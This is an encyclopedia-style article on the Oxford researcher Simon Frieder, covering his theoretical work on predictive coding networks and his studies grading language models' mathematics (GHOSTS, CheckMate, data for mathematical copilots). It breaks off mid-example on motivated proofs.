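# Simon Frieder: career and research on AI and mathematics

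## Education, early research and current roles

Simon Frieder is a machine learning researcher at the University of Oxford who studies how well AI systems do mathematics. Frieder manages the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, a $10 million fund for publicly shared AI models that can reason mathematically, and founded the Fields Model Initiative, which supports open models for mathematics. Frieder gives both roles on the Luma page *Open-Source AI4Math*, for an informal gathering Frieder hosted alongside the machine learning conference ICML. Japan's National Institute of Informatics also introduced Frieder as "the main AIMO organiser", affiliated with Oxford, in *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026). Before this work, Frieder proved theorems about neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are tuned by training on examples.

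A few terms recur throughout Frieder's later work. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text, that answers prompts by generating text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's training data, which can inflate the model's score. One way to avoid it is to finish training before the problems become public, as the developers of the proof-writing model FM-Pochi-32B did with every version before the 2026 IMO, according to Hugging Face's *FM-Pochi-32B* page. A formal proof is written in a language, such as Lean, that lets a computer check every step. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone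 can download; a fully open model also comes with its training data and code.

### Career

Frieder did doctoral research at Oxford in the group of Thomas Lukasiewicz, a computer scientist who also holds a post at TU Wien in Vienna. Frieder's University of Oxford page lists seven papers, the earliest from December 2021, all co-authored by Lukasiewicz. The page is titled *Frieder Simon*, with the surname first, so a search of Oxford's site for "Simon Frieder", the name used on the papers, can miss it.

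In late 2023, Oxford's computer science department introduced Frieder as a "final-year doctoral student" in *DPhil the Future*, its series on doctoral research. By May 2025, NII had announced a seminar by "Dr. Simon Frieder" in *Talk on "The AIMO (AI Math Olympiad) and LLMs' mathematical abilities"* (2025). The new title suggests that Frieder had finished the doctorate by then, but it is weak evidence. Oxford's people page gives no thesis title, award date or earlier degrees, so neither the completion of the doctorate nor Frieder's education before Oxford is firmly documented.

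The other affiliations overlap with the Oxford years, and most are undated. Frieder's time at NII came early, since NII's note on a later seminar describes Frieder as "a former internship student in our lab". The profile *Simon Frieder*, on the academic network Loop, lists a researcher position at NII alongside the Oxford doctorate. In Vienna, TU Wien's *Frieder Simon* page lists Frieder as a visiting scientist in its Artificial Intelligence Techniques unit, and a paper from September 2024 lists Frieder's affiliations as Oxford and the mathematics department of the University of Vienna. Frieder is also linked to Cambridge through the mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who sits on the AIMO Prize's advisory committee.

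### Predictive coding networks

Frieder's first research topic was predictive coding, a neuroscience theory of the cortex. According to the theory, each level of processing predicts the activity of a neighbouring level, and the brain learns from its prediction errors. Machine learning researchers turned the theory into a kind of neural network, hoping for an alternative to backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard training method, which works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed to it.

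A predictive coding network is a stack of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, its activities, which can be written x₀ for the input layer, x₁ for the next and so on. Layer *l* − 1 supplies a prediction of the activities in layer *l*, namely *f*(W*ₗ*x*ₗ*₋₁), where W*ₗ* is a matrix of weights and *f* is an activation function, a fixed curve that acts on each number separately. The difference between the actual activities and the prediction is the layer's error. The network's energy is half the sum of all the squared errors:

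E = ½ Σ ‖x*ₗ* − *f*(W*ₗ*x*ₗ*₋₁)‖²

In an ordinary network, the input determines all the other activities in a single pass. Here the activities are separate variables. To make a prediction, the user fixes the input layer and lets the rest adjust. In training, the user also fixes the output layer at the correct answer. The free activities then move in small steps that lower the energy until, ideally, they settle at a fixed point. The weights change only after that, also to lower the energy.

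A made-up toy network illustrates the process. It has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The function *f* leaves numbers unchanged, both weights are 1, the input is fixed at 1 and the target is 2. An ordinary forward pass would set the hidden unit to 1, leaving an error of 1 at the output and an energy of ½. Settling moves the hidden unit to 1.5, which splits the error equally between the hidden unit and the output and lowers the energy to ¼.

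Whether the unit reaches the fixed point depends on the weights. If each step has size γ and the second weight is *w*, every step multiplies the distance to the fixed point by 1 − γ(1 + *w*²). With γ = 0.1 and *w* = 1, the factor is 0.8, so the distance shrinks. With *w* = 5, the factor is −1.6, so the hidden unit overshoots by more each time and never settles. A smaller step would fix this case, but the example helps show why large weights are dangerous.

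If the activities have not settled, training adjusts the weights using a state that means little. Yet users of these networks had relied on numerical experiments alone to check that the activities settle. In *(Non-)Convergence Results for Predictive Coding Networks*, Frieder and Lukasiewicz (2022) studied the question using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of quantities that change by a fixed rule. Their positive result is that the network converges for any input if the weights and initial values are sufficiently small. According to the version of the abstract on Oxford's site, this holds in both the prediction and training stages.

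For the negative result, Frieder and Lukasiewicz found a small network outside the region of small weights and small initial values that fails to converge, contrary to what many in the field believed. The mechanism is a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, which can occur in systems that advance in discrete steps. Near a fixed point, each step scales small displacements by certain factors, and if all of these are below 1 in size, the displacements die out. In a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, a pair of complex factors grows past 1 in size as a parameter changes. Because the factors are complex, a displacement rotates as it grows. The fixed point becomes unstable and a closed curve appears around it, and a state on that curve stays on it. The activities can therefore keep moving around the curve, remaining bounded but never converging.

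The two results leave many cases undecided. Small weights are sufficient for convergence, but a network with larger weights may still converge. The single counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often real networks fail. Because the network in the counterexample is small, scale doesn't explain its failure.

Others have since proved convergence under different assumptions. *Tight Stability, Convergence, and Robustness Bounds for Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) contains stability bounds for networks with Lipschitz activation functions, meaning functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input. But coming to rest is not the same as coming to rest in a good place. Frieder, Pinchetti and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Bad Minima of Predictive Coding Energy Functions*, worked through a network simple enough that they could examine its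 fixed points in training one by one. They showed that popular activation functions do not guarantee that the network minimizes its energy. One of these is the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. (The ReLU is a Lipschitz function, so the two papers are partly about the same networks.)

Frieder also had a smaller part in two papers on these networks. "Associative Memories via Predictive Coding" (2021), on which Oxford lists Frieder as fourth of eight authors, uses a predictive coding network as a memory that can restore a stored pattern from a damaged or partial copy. "Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks – Made Simple" (2025), on which Frieder is seventh of twelve, compares the networks with ordinary ones on image classification and image generation.

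The benchmark results are mixed. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2023) had proved in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* that a form of predictive coding training reaches the same minima as backpropagation, and concluded that the networks should in principle learn and scale equally well. According to VERSES, an AI company that collaborated on the benchmark, predictive coding matched backpropagation on two demanding image datasets in convolutional networks (the standard design for images) of five and seven layers, but at nine layers, and in the deeper designs known as ResNets, its performance fell while that of backpropagation rose. This is a serious limitation because most of the gains in modern machine learning have come from depth.

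### Learning in high dimensions

Frieder's other theoretical work is about how much data a network needs. *Dimension-independent learning rates for high-dimensional classification problems* (Lerma-Pineda, Petersen, Frieder and Lukasiewicz, 2024) studies yes-or-no classification of points with *d* coordinates. For an image, *d* is the number of pixels, which is typically very large. Many methods suffer from the "curse of dimensionality": their performance deteriorates exponentially as *d* grows.

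No method can avoid the curse of dimensionality for every classification, so the result depends on what one assumes about the boundary between the two classes. Lerma-Pineda and colleagues assume that the boundary is the graph of a function *f*, so that a point is labelled 1 or 0 according to whether one chosen coordinate lies above or below the value of *f* at the others. They also assume that *f* belongs to a space called RBV². Roughly, membership depends on how sparse the second derivatives are after *f* is integrated over every flat slice of the space (the Radon transform). This assumption has some justification, because such functions arise naturally when one trains a network with a single hidden layer and a penalty on large weights, which is a common way to train.

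In the first of the proof's two parts, Lerma-Pineda and colleagues show that a good network exists. A network with one hidden layer of *N* neurons and bounded weights can approximate *f* everywhere to within a constant times *N* to the power −(*d* + 3)/(2*d*). A second hidden layer then turns the approximation into a classifier, using two ReLUs to form a steep ramp that approximates the jump from 0 to 1. The classifier can go wrong only in a thin strip around the true boundary, so errors are rare as long as the data do not concentrate in such strips.

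The second part concerns learning from *m* labelled examples. Choose the network that fits the examples best, from a class whose size grows with *m* in a prescribed way. Its expected error rate on new points is then at most a constant times

*m* to the power −(*d* + 3)/(3*d* + 3) + κ,

where κ is a positive number that one may choose as small as one likes. For *d* = 4 the fraction is 7/15, or about 0.47. For *d* = 100 it is about 0.34, and it never drops below 1/3. Setting κ aside, to cut the guaranteed error tenfold takes about 140 times as much data in four dimensions and about 870 times as much in a hundred. The factor stays below 1,000 however large *d* becomes. If the fraction were 1/*d*, as it can be where the curse applies, a hundred dimensions would require 10¹⁰⁰ times as much.

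This is what "dimension-independent" means here, though the term slightly overstates the result. The exponent still varies with *d*, within a narrow range. The constant factor also depends on *d*, and the theorem does not limit how fast it grows, so the bound could still be useless for a realistic number of examples. The result also assumes that the labels contain no errors and that training finds the best-fitting network, which the usual algorithms do not guarantee.

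Lerma-Pineda and colleagues added experiments in two, three and four dimensions, with boundaries made from sine waves. Networks learned the boundary better when its RBV² norm was limited than when only its maximum or average height was limited. This supports the choice of function space but is weak evidence about high dimensions, since even a tiny image has hundreds of pixels.

### The turn to language models

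In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Frieder and seven co-authors published the first version of "Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT". They graded by hand the chatbot's answers to a new collection of prompts called GHOSTS. Lukasiewicz, Luca Pinchetti and Tommaso Salvatori had also worked on the predictive coding research. Two other co-authors, Philipp Petersen and Julius Berner, were mathematicians.

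Petersen, of the mathematics department at the University of Vienna, works on the theory of neural networks, particularly on which functions a network of a given size can approximate. The learning-rates paper belongs to that line of research. Berner, who took a doctorate at the same university, works on the theory of deep learning and on neural network methods for solving differential equations. Both also joined Frieder and Lukasiewicz on "Large Language Models for Mathematicians", which appeared in December 2023 in *International Mathematical News*, and in 2024 Berner co-authored a proposal for an IMO dataset. Frieder continued to publish on the older subjects well after the first work on ChatGPT, with the paper on bad minima in 2024 and the predictive coding benchmark in 2025.

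## Grading language models' mathematics by hand

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the evidence about its mathematical ability was mostly anecdotes on social media. Existing benchmarks were little help because most covered elementary mathematics and many checked only a final answer, such as a number. In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether the chatbot could help a professional mathematician, whose work consists largely of proofs. A program can't grade a proof in ordinary language by matching it to a stored solution, because the same theorem can have many valid proofs. Frieder and colleagues cite a collection of 122 proofs of the Pythagorean theorem as an example. They therefore read and graded 1,636 answers by hand.

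### The GHOSTS dataset

GHOSTS contains 709 prompts in six parts, which the paper calls subdatasets. Their initials, with the T of MATH, spell the name.

| Subdataset | Prompts | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Text | 130 | Solve exercises from textbooks on functional analysis, topology and probability |
| Holes-in-Proofs | 162 | Fill a gap in a proof, or finish it |
| Olympiad-Problem-Solving | 101 | Solve problems from a training book for mathematical competitions |
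| Symbolic-Integration | 100 | Find the integral of a formula |
| MATH | 138 | Solve problems from MATH, an existing benchmark of school competition problems |
| Search-Engine-Aspects | 78 | State a definition, name an object from its description, or outline the proof of a named theorem |

Someone pasted each prompt into a fresh chat, asked no follow-up questions, and recorded the reply for a co-author to grade. The graders ranged from holders of master's degrees to professors of mathematics, and the more senior ones took the harder prompts. They graded two versions of ChatGPT, released on 9 and 30 January 2023, on all 709 prompts and on 24 reworded olympiad prompts. They graded GPT-4, which came out that March, only on miniGHOSTS, a subset of 170 prompts. The total of 1,636 ratings (2 × 733 + 170) took several hundred hours.

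Ratings run from 1 to 5, and the grading guide explains them with examples. A 1 means that the model misunderstood the question, for example by answering a number theory question with facts about differential equations. If the user asks for the prime divisors of 111, which are 3 and 37, the reply "8 and 6" earns a 2 (understood, but entirely wrong) and "3 and 6" earns a 3 (partly correct). For 222, the reply "3 and 37" earns a 4 because it omits only the 2. A 5 is completely correct.

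The pass mark is 3.5. Answers that at least address the question score between 2 and 5, so 3.5 represents 50% of the available points. This is a reasonable convention, but an average can hide how much the answers vary in quality. A model that gives perfect answers (5) half the time and worthless ones (2) the other half also averages 3.5.

Every rating of 2, 3 or 4 also needed at least one error code. The codes cover missing information (e1), a few wrong or vague statements (e2), many such statements or one very vague one (e3), wrong computations (e4), faulty logic (e5, with five subtypes) and breaking the rules of the problem (e6). Warning codes are for lesser faults, such as rambling or changing the notation, and even a perfect answer can have them. Frieder and colleagues compare the human grader to a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code and reports errors and warnings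 in it.

### A false counterexample

One prompt, from Walter Rudin's textbook *Functional Analysis*, is to prove that if two sets A and B in a topological vector space are compact, then so is A + B, the set of all sums *a* + *b* with *a* from A and *b* from B. A topological vector space is a space in which vectors can be added and scaled, and both operations are continuous. A set is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of those sets are enough to cover it. In the plane, this amounts to being closed and bounded.

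The 30 January version of ChatGPT replied that the statement is false and offered a counterexample. It took A to be the horizontal segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and B to be the vertical segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1). It correctly found that their sum is the square of points with both coordinates between −1 and 1, but then asserted that the square is not compact. The square is compact because it is bounded and includes its edges, so the example is an instance of the theorem.

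The actual proof is short. The set of all pairs (*a*, *b*) is compact, because the product of two compact sets is compact. Addition, which sends each pair to *a* + *b*, is continuous by the definition of the space. Continuous functions send compact sets to compact sets, so A + B is compact.

The answer received a 2, with the codes e3, e5_2 (a missing step in the proof) and e5_4 (an inference without support). The last code fits the step from "this is the square" to "this is not compact", which ChatGPT did not justify. The grader also recorded the model's apparent confidence as high. ChatGPT and GPT-4 almost never expressed doubt, even when they were completely wrong, which makes such answers risky for the students most likely to ask for them.

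### Results from early 2023

The 9 January version of ChatGPT averaged 3.20 and the 30 January version 3.29, both below the pass mark. GPT-4 averaged 4.15 on miniGHOSTS. These scores are now out of date, since by 2026 AI systems were proving conjectures that had been open for decades.

ChatGPT did worst on the olympiad problems. The 9 January version got a 2 on three quarters of them, a 4 on one and a 5 on none. In one problem, a player starts with an ordinary chessboard and can switch the colours of all the squares in a row, a column or a 2 × 2 block. The task is to decide whether the player can reach a board with exactly one black square. This is impossible because each move switches an even number of squares, so the number of black squares, which starts at 32, stays even. ChatGPT claimed that repainting a single 2 × 2 block would do it.

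GPT-4 passed every file of miniGHOSTS except the olympiad problems and the second chapter of Rudin's book, though some of its passes were narrow. A file is part of a subdataset, such as the exercises from one textbook chapter.

On integrals, the models were compared with a neural network that Guillaume Lample and François Charton had trained in 2019 for symbolic mathematics and that could do little else. It had solved nearly all of 500 test integrals. On 100 integrals from the same source, the 9 January version of ChatGPT averaged 2.51, and 70% of its ratings were 2s. It even got the integral of *x*²/2 wrong, giving *x*³/3 instead of *x*³/6 (plus a constant). GPT-4 averaged 3.50, exactly the pass mark, but on only ten integrals.

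ChatGPT did best when the user described a mathematical object and asked for its name. The 9 January version averaged 4.30 on these prompts. Frieder and colleagues therefore recommended it as a mathematical search engine for users who know enough to spot a wrong answer. Ordinary search engines are poor at this task because a person who doesn't know an object's name has no keyword to type. ChatGPT still made mistakes with words that have several meanings. In a prompt about topology, for example, it took "closed" to mean "algebraically closed".

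### How far to trust the ratings

One author graded each answer, knowing which model had written it. A second grader reviewed a random sample of fewer than ten ratings from each dataset. Frieder and colleagues acknowledge that graders sometimes disagree fundamentally about what an answer deserves. They chose to use their limited time to cover more prompts rather than assign more graders to each one. That choice is defensible, but it leaves the rate of agreement between graders unknown.

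The appendix gives some reason to worry. It prints a selection of ChatGPT's best answers, and in one of these, responding to a proof-completion prompt, ChatGPT found 8 solutions of cos(*x*/4) = cos *x* between 0 and 24π. There are 20. The solutions in that range are 14 multiples of 8π/5 and 8 multiples of 8π/3, with two numbers on both lists. ChatGPT used the right method but left out most of the values, a mistake a reader could easily miss.

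Slips like this can't explain large gaps, such as the one between olympiad problems and naming objects, but they matter more for small differences. The average ratings of the two ChatGPT versions differ by only 0.09, about 1.3 times the standard error, assuming the ratings are independent. OpenAI promised better mathematics in its release notes for the 30 January version, but these averages are weak evidence of any improvement.

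Trying each prompt only once adds more noise, since a chatbot's answer can change between attempts. Both ChatGPT versions earned about the same number of 4s, but fewer than half of these were on the same prompts. That could be due to the update or to chance, and only repeated attempts with the same version could show which. A single attempt may also understate what a model can do with help, but when Frieder and colleagues reworded 24 olympiad prompts, for example by asking for a step-by-step answer, ChatGPT's average score rose only slightly. It made fewer false statements and computational errors but more errors of logic.

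Contamination is another problem, since many of the prompts come from famous textbooks or public websites and the models may have seen them in training. Frieder and his coauthors tried to limit this in parts of GHOSTS. They took the integrals from a dataset in Polish notation, which puts each operation before the things it acts on, and rewrote them in standard notation, so the models had probably not seen them in that form. The olympiad book does contain solutions, but they are so terse that repeating one would not be a good answer. Contamination would normally raise scores, so it is a poor explanation for ChatGPT's failures, but it could help explain successes such as GPT-4's perfect ratings on 70% of the miniGHOSTS problems from MATH, a public benchmark.

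Comparing 4.15 with 3.29 needs the most care because the two averages come from different sets of prompts. miniGHOSTS has ten prompts from each of the 17 files. The authors chose them so that the 30 January ChatGPT's ratings had roughly the same average and spread in each small file as in the full one. But the full files differ in size. Olympiad problems and integrals, on which ChatGPT did badly, make up 28% of GHOSTS and only 12% of miniGHOSTS, so matching the files one by one does not guarantee that the overall averages match.

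The paper also compares both models on the same 170 prompts, which is the fair test. GPT-4 had almost twice as many perfect ratings as ChatGPT and about half as many 1s and 2s, so the improvement was real, though its true size may not be 0.86 points. The results for single files are much less reliable. With ten prompts and a typical spread of ratings, the margin of error is around 0.7 points either way, which is enough to turn a narrow pass into a fail.

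The paper said that anyone hoping to pass a graduate exam with ChatGPT "would be better off copying from your average peer". That was probably true of ChatGPT in January 2023, but no graduate students took the test, so the comparison rests on the authors' sense of what such students can do.

### Working with the model

GHOSTS allowed no follow-up questions, on the grounds that users want a correct answer without a long dialogue. But mathematicians usually question an answer they doubt, and *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang et al., 2023) studied what happens when they do. Frieder was third of the 14 authors, after Katherine Collins and Albert Jiang, who led the work. Lukasiewicz and Gowers were also authors.

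They built CheckMate, a platform on which people chat with a model and rate its replies. The problems were 54 undergraduate-level theorems from the website ProofWiki, nine from each of six fields. Participants first said how confident they were of solving a problem alone. They then worked on it with a model for up to 20 exchanges and rated each reply's correctness and helpfulness from 0 to 6. Each participant used InstructGPT (a forerunner of ChatGPT), ChatGPT and GPT-4, with a different problem for each, and ranked the three at the end without knowing which was which. The volunteers, who ranged from undergraduates to professors, submitted 25 entries with 261 exchanges in total, which the team released as a dataset called MathConverse.

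Raters preferred GPT-4 most often. Their ratings for correctness and helpfulness were closely correlated, at 0.83 (1 would be a perfect match). This may be partly an artefact, because the same person gave both ratings and may be inclined to think a useful reply correct. One GPT-4 reply got only 2 for correctness but 4 for helpfulness, because although it was full of errors, it outlined a correct proof and mentioned the theorem that the proof needed. Other replies were entirely correct but so long-winded that they helped little. GHOSTS has one rating for the quality of an answer, so it can't easily record either case.

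In the conversations, over 90% of opening messages asked for a definition, asked a general question about the topic, pasted in the whole problem or requested a single step. People with little experience of AI were more likely to paste in the whole problem, which is how GHOSTS poses its exercises. In their next message, users more often corrected the model or asked why it had done something. Some ended up in what Collins and colleagues call "frustration cycles", which a test with one reply per prompt cannot detect. In these cycles, the user pointed out an error, and the model apologised and then made it again.

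Participants scored the replies for correctness themselves, so the scores may not reflect errors they failed to notice. Some who doubted that they could solve a problem alone gave full marks for correctness to wrong replies, which is a finding about users as well as a weakness of the study.

In a second part of the study, three mathematicians questioned GPT-4 at length. William Hart, a number theorist, asked it to prove that

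3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + …))).

GPT-4 wrongly assumed that the expression under every root was the same. Hart then suggested removing the roots one at a time. Squaring both sides gives 9 = 1 + 2 × 4, so the next root must equal 4. Squaring again gives 16 = 1 + 3 × 5, so the root after that must equal 5, and a pattern emerges. GPT-4 took the hint but made algebraic and numerical errors on every attempt. These errors showed that it couldn't do the school algebra even when it had the idea, whereas a single failed answer might have suggested that it lacked the idea.

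Answers to follow-up questions can also count in a model's favour. Wenda Li, who works on formal mathematics, asked GPT-4 to prove Chebyshev's inequality, which says that a random quantity lies *k* or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/*k*². The proof is in many textbooks, so a correct answer could have come from memory. Li then asked whether the proof still worked for particular values of *k*, and GPT-4 correctly answered that it fails for *k* = √2 − 2, which is negative. Gowers's assessment was more mixed. When he asked for an example of a mathematical object, GPT-4 tended to name one first and justify it afterwards, often with an obviously flawed argument. But it answered several other questions in ways that were hard to dismiss as parroting.

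The study is small, and since it stored no identifiers, the 25 entries may come from fewer than 25 people. It found the same weakness in algebra and strength in definitions as GHOSTS, which is useful support but not fully independent, because Frieder and Lukasiewicz worked on both studies.

### Other problems, other graders

Hand grading is hard to keep up as new models appear. In the preprint, Frieder and colleagues planned to test GPT-4 on all of GHOSTS, but the final version, which the University of Oxford dates to December 2023, still reports its results on 170 prompts. That version adds microGHOSTS, a set of 14 hard prompts with worked solutions, meant to let people without mathematical training check models quickly. The GHOSTS repository of Frieder and colleagues (2023) summarises results for the same three models and no later ones.

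If almost every olympiad answer gets a 2, the grades don't distinguish a weak model from a slightly better one. To address this gap in difficulty, Frieder, as first author, and Mirek Olšák, Berner and Lukasiewicz next proposed a text-only collection of competition problems harder than those in MATH, including the easiest IMO problems, in *The IMO Small Challenge* (2024). They presented it with a preliminary version of the data in a track for very short papers at the machine learning conference ICLR. *The IMO Small Challenge* also criticises GHOSTS by name for focusing too little on problem-solving. The criticism is fair, since only 101 of the 709 prompts in GHOSTS are olympiad problems. An intermediate dataset of this kind soon became unnecessary, because in July 2026, as AFP reported, AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 100% on that year's IMO.

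Frieder also co-authored *Language Models as Science Tutors* (2024), which reduces the work of grading by using language models as the graders. The paper introduces TutorEval, a test of models as scientific assistants, and a companion dataset called TutorChat. Using models as graders makes it practical to grade far more answers and to judge qualities that standard automatic scores miss. However, the grader may have the same weaknesses as the model it grades. For example, the version of ChatGPT that answered that a closed square was not compact might well have accepted the false counterexample.

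In a later experiment called First Proof, researchers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems built specifically for mathematics on research-level problems. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the researchers considered human referees essential because AI can reach a solution by unconventional routes and can also make answers up.

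## Proposals for language models and data that serve mathematicians

By the end of 2023, Frieder and three of his GHOSTS co-authors had written practical advice for mathematicians. In *Large Language Models for Mathematicians*, Frieder, Berner and colleagues (2023) explained how a language model produces an answer, and used this to predict where it would go wrong and what it would be good for.

### How the models work and what to use them for

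A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-4, for example, splits "discontinuity" into "dis", "contin" and "uity". The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position in the text. The resulting lists go through a stack of blocks in a design called the transformer. In each block, a step called self-attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones.

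From each embedding, the model computes three new lists (a query, a key and a value) using weights it learned in training. To update token *i*, it multiplies that token's query, entry by entry, with the key of each token *j* up to and including *i*, adds up the products, and divides by √*k*, where *k* is the length of the lists. The results are scores *s*₁, …, *sᵢ*, which the model turns into positive weights that add up to 1:

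weight of token *j* = exp(*sⱼ*) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*sᵢ*))

For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The model uses these weights to average the values, transforms the result again and adds it to the old list for token *i*.

After the last block, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Given the text "Prove that pi", GPT-2, an older model, gives "is" the highest probability. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. In training, the developers run the model on existing text and adjust the weights to make the actual next token more probable.

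Mathematicians sketch an argument, skip the steps they are sure of, and go back to repair the rest, whereas the models of 2023 rarely revised what they had written. Frieder and colleagues also argued that if every word has the same independent chance of being wrong, the chance of a flawless proof falls exponentially with its length. At a hypothetical error rate of one word in a thousand, a 1,000-word proof would be flawless 37% of the time and a 3,000-word proof 5% of the time. The argument depends heavily on errors being independent, and it doesn't apply to a system that can find and fix a bad step.

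Another expected fault was answering a more common question than the one asked. When a user asked for a function that is continuous at exactly one point, ChatGPT gave the function equal to *x*² for *x* ≠ 0 and 1 at 0. That function is continuous everywhere except at 0, so it answers the reverse question, which probably appears more often in training texts. A correct answer is the function equal to *x* at rational numbers and 0 at irrational ones. The models also struggled with arithmetic because they had no built-in calculator, though plug-ins were starting to provide one.

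So mathematicians should use a model in four more limited ways instead of asking it for a whole proof. It can search for definitions, names and references, but it may invent them, and it may favour over-hyped papers over neglected ones. It can suggest ideas for a proof, most likely standard ones, which would help a newcomer to a field more than an expert. It can look for mistakes in a proof. The user can often confirm these at once, but can't assume that the model has found them all. And it can draft part of a proof and improve it after feedback.

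Frieder and colleagues concluded that language models were currently "not on a trajectory to replace mathematicians", but they expected specialised theorem-proving models to follow, perhaps ones that combine language models with programs such as Lean.

### Three classes of system

A year later, Frieder led a larger project on what is needed to build better assistants. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, 2024) sorts AI systems for mathematics into three classes with fluid boundaries.

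Specialised systems handle one well-defined area, need expert input and can't explain their output. One example is AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems that the user enters in a formal language. General systems, which Frieder and colleagues call mathematical copilots, work in any area, converse in ordinary language, read images and use other software as tools, including the specialised systems. A copilot should also improve the user's understanding and guide them towards new discoveries. Frieder and colleagues regarded the language models of 2024 as early predecessors of copilots. Fully automated systems would develop theorems and whole theories from a user only pointing them at a result.

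Frieder and colleagues considered fully automated systems "currently out of reach" because they expected people to build them from copilots, perhaps by running a copilot in a loop, and the data that copilots needed did not exist. Most of the paper is therefore about the problems with existing data.

### Faults in existing datasets

The most obvious weakness of existing benchmarks was their difficulty. A problem can be hard because its terms rest on many layers of definitions, as in algebraic geometry, or because its proof takes great ingenuity, as in the IMO. The two most popular benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K (a set of arithmetic word problems), had little of the first kind of difficulty, and a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 had already scored 91% on MATH. Harder datasets were often small. AlphaGeometry was tested on 30 IMO geometry problems, which Frieder and colleagues thought too few for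 accurate comparisons. It solved 25, a score with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

Most benchmarks also marked answers only as right or wrong, which showed that a model failed but not how. Frieder and colleagues preferred labels for types of error, like those in GHOSTS, and suggested calculating a rating from the labels rather than asking graders for a number. Automatic grading could not handle proofs, and language models were not yet good enough at mathematics to replace human graders. As a compromise, experts could annotate a reference proof in detail, and a language model could use the notes to rule out at least some wrong answers.

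Almost every dataset was limited to textbook questions, each meant to be answered in a single reply. A mathematician might also ask for a counterexample, or whether anyone has already proved something similar, or whether a proof constructs an object or only shows that one exists.

Frieder and colleagues recommended detecting contamination by keeping part of a dataset secret and comparing a model's scores on the secret and public parts. The secret problems must match the public ones in field, difficulty and method of proof without being trivial variants of them. This works best for open-weight models, because testing a commercial model over the internet reveals the secret problems to its developer, who may train on them later.

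Formal proofs avoid the grading problem but have other faults. Isabelle, a proof language like Lean, has a tool called Sledgehammer that passes small statements to automatic provers. People therefore tend to break formal proofs into pieces that such a tool can finish, and a model may score well because it is good at calling the tool. Frieder and colleagues cite an experiment in which models did much worse without the common automated steps, even on theorems that people had proved without them.

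Formal libraries also contain near-duplicates. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has a separate entry for *a* + *b* + (*c* + *d*) = *a* + *c* + (*b* + *d*), which follows easily from the basic laws of addition. Isabelle's archive has at least five versions of category theory. If researchers split such a library at random into training and test sets, the test set may include theorems that appear in the training set in another form. A fairer test uses theorems from areas that nobody had formalised before.

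### Recording how mathematicians work

Even with all these faults corrected, datasets would still leave out most of what mathematicians do, because textbooks and papers present finished results. Frieder and colleagues wanted datasets of workflows, the sequences of small tasks that people carry out to reach a result.

One of their examples is about how fast the solution *u* of a differential equation can grow. The mathematician chooses an energy, a quantity *E* that depends on *u*, then computes its derivative, bounds it and deduces a bound on *E*. For example, though this case is not from the paper, if *u*′ = *u* cos *u* and *E* = *u*², then *E*′ = 2*uu*′ = 2*u*² cos *u*, which is at most 2*E* because a cosine never exceeds 1. So *E* grows no faster than e²ᵗ, and the size of *u* no faster than eᵗ. Each item in the dataset would contain the equation, the energy, its derivative, the bound and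 the final inequality, with text connecting them. A program could generate the formulas, and a model trained on many such items could try different energies and leave the calculus to other software.

This seems feasible for short routines, but Frieder and colleagues concede that it gets much harder for research. They describe an eight-step workflow for defining an invariant in low-dimensional topology, and note that the number of examples needed to cover all combinations of options grows exponentially with the number of steps. Just five options at each step would give 390,625 combinations.

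Much of this knowledge is also never written down. Researchers could follow a project from start to finish, but that would burden the mathematicians involved. Frieder and colleagues therefore suggested starting with transcripts of lectures, seminars and panel discussions. Conference conversations would be closer to current research, but participants would have to agree to be recorded, which is a lot to ask of people discussing unfinished ideas.

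The easiest of their proposals to carry out is a datasheet, a questionnaire that the creators of a mathematical dataset fill in and publish with it. It extends a general form that other researchers designed for machine learning datasets. The new questions cover whether the dataset contains only finished results, who judged the difficulty, how many people checked the answers and, for formal proofs, which version of the language and libraries the creators used. A datasheet makes weaknesses easy to see, such as the single grader per answer in GHOSTS, but it doesn't improve the data.

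### Motivated proofs

One proposal builds on the idea of a motivated proof, which the mathematician George Pólya discussed in a 1949 article. Such a proof explains where each step comes from, whereas an ordinary proof may introduce the key formula without explaining its origin and then check that it works.

A simple example in the paper's appendix uses the theorem that some polynomial *P* satisfies *P*(*n*) = 0 + 1 + … + *n* for every whole number *n* ≥ 0.

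**Ordinary proof.** Let *P*(*n*) = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 be the proposed formula for the sum of the integers from 0 to *n*. It is correct for *n* = 0. If it is correct for *n*, then the sum up to *n* + 1 is *n*(*n* + 1)/2 + (*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2, so it is correct for *n* + 1 too. By induction, it is correct for every integer *n* ≥ 0.

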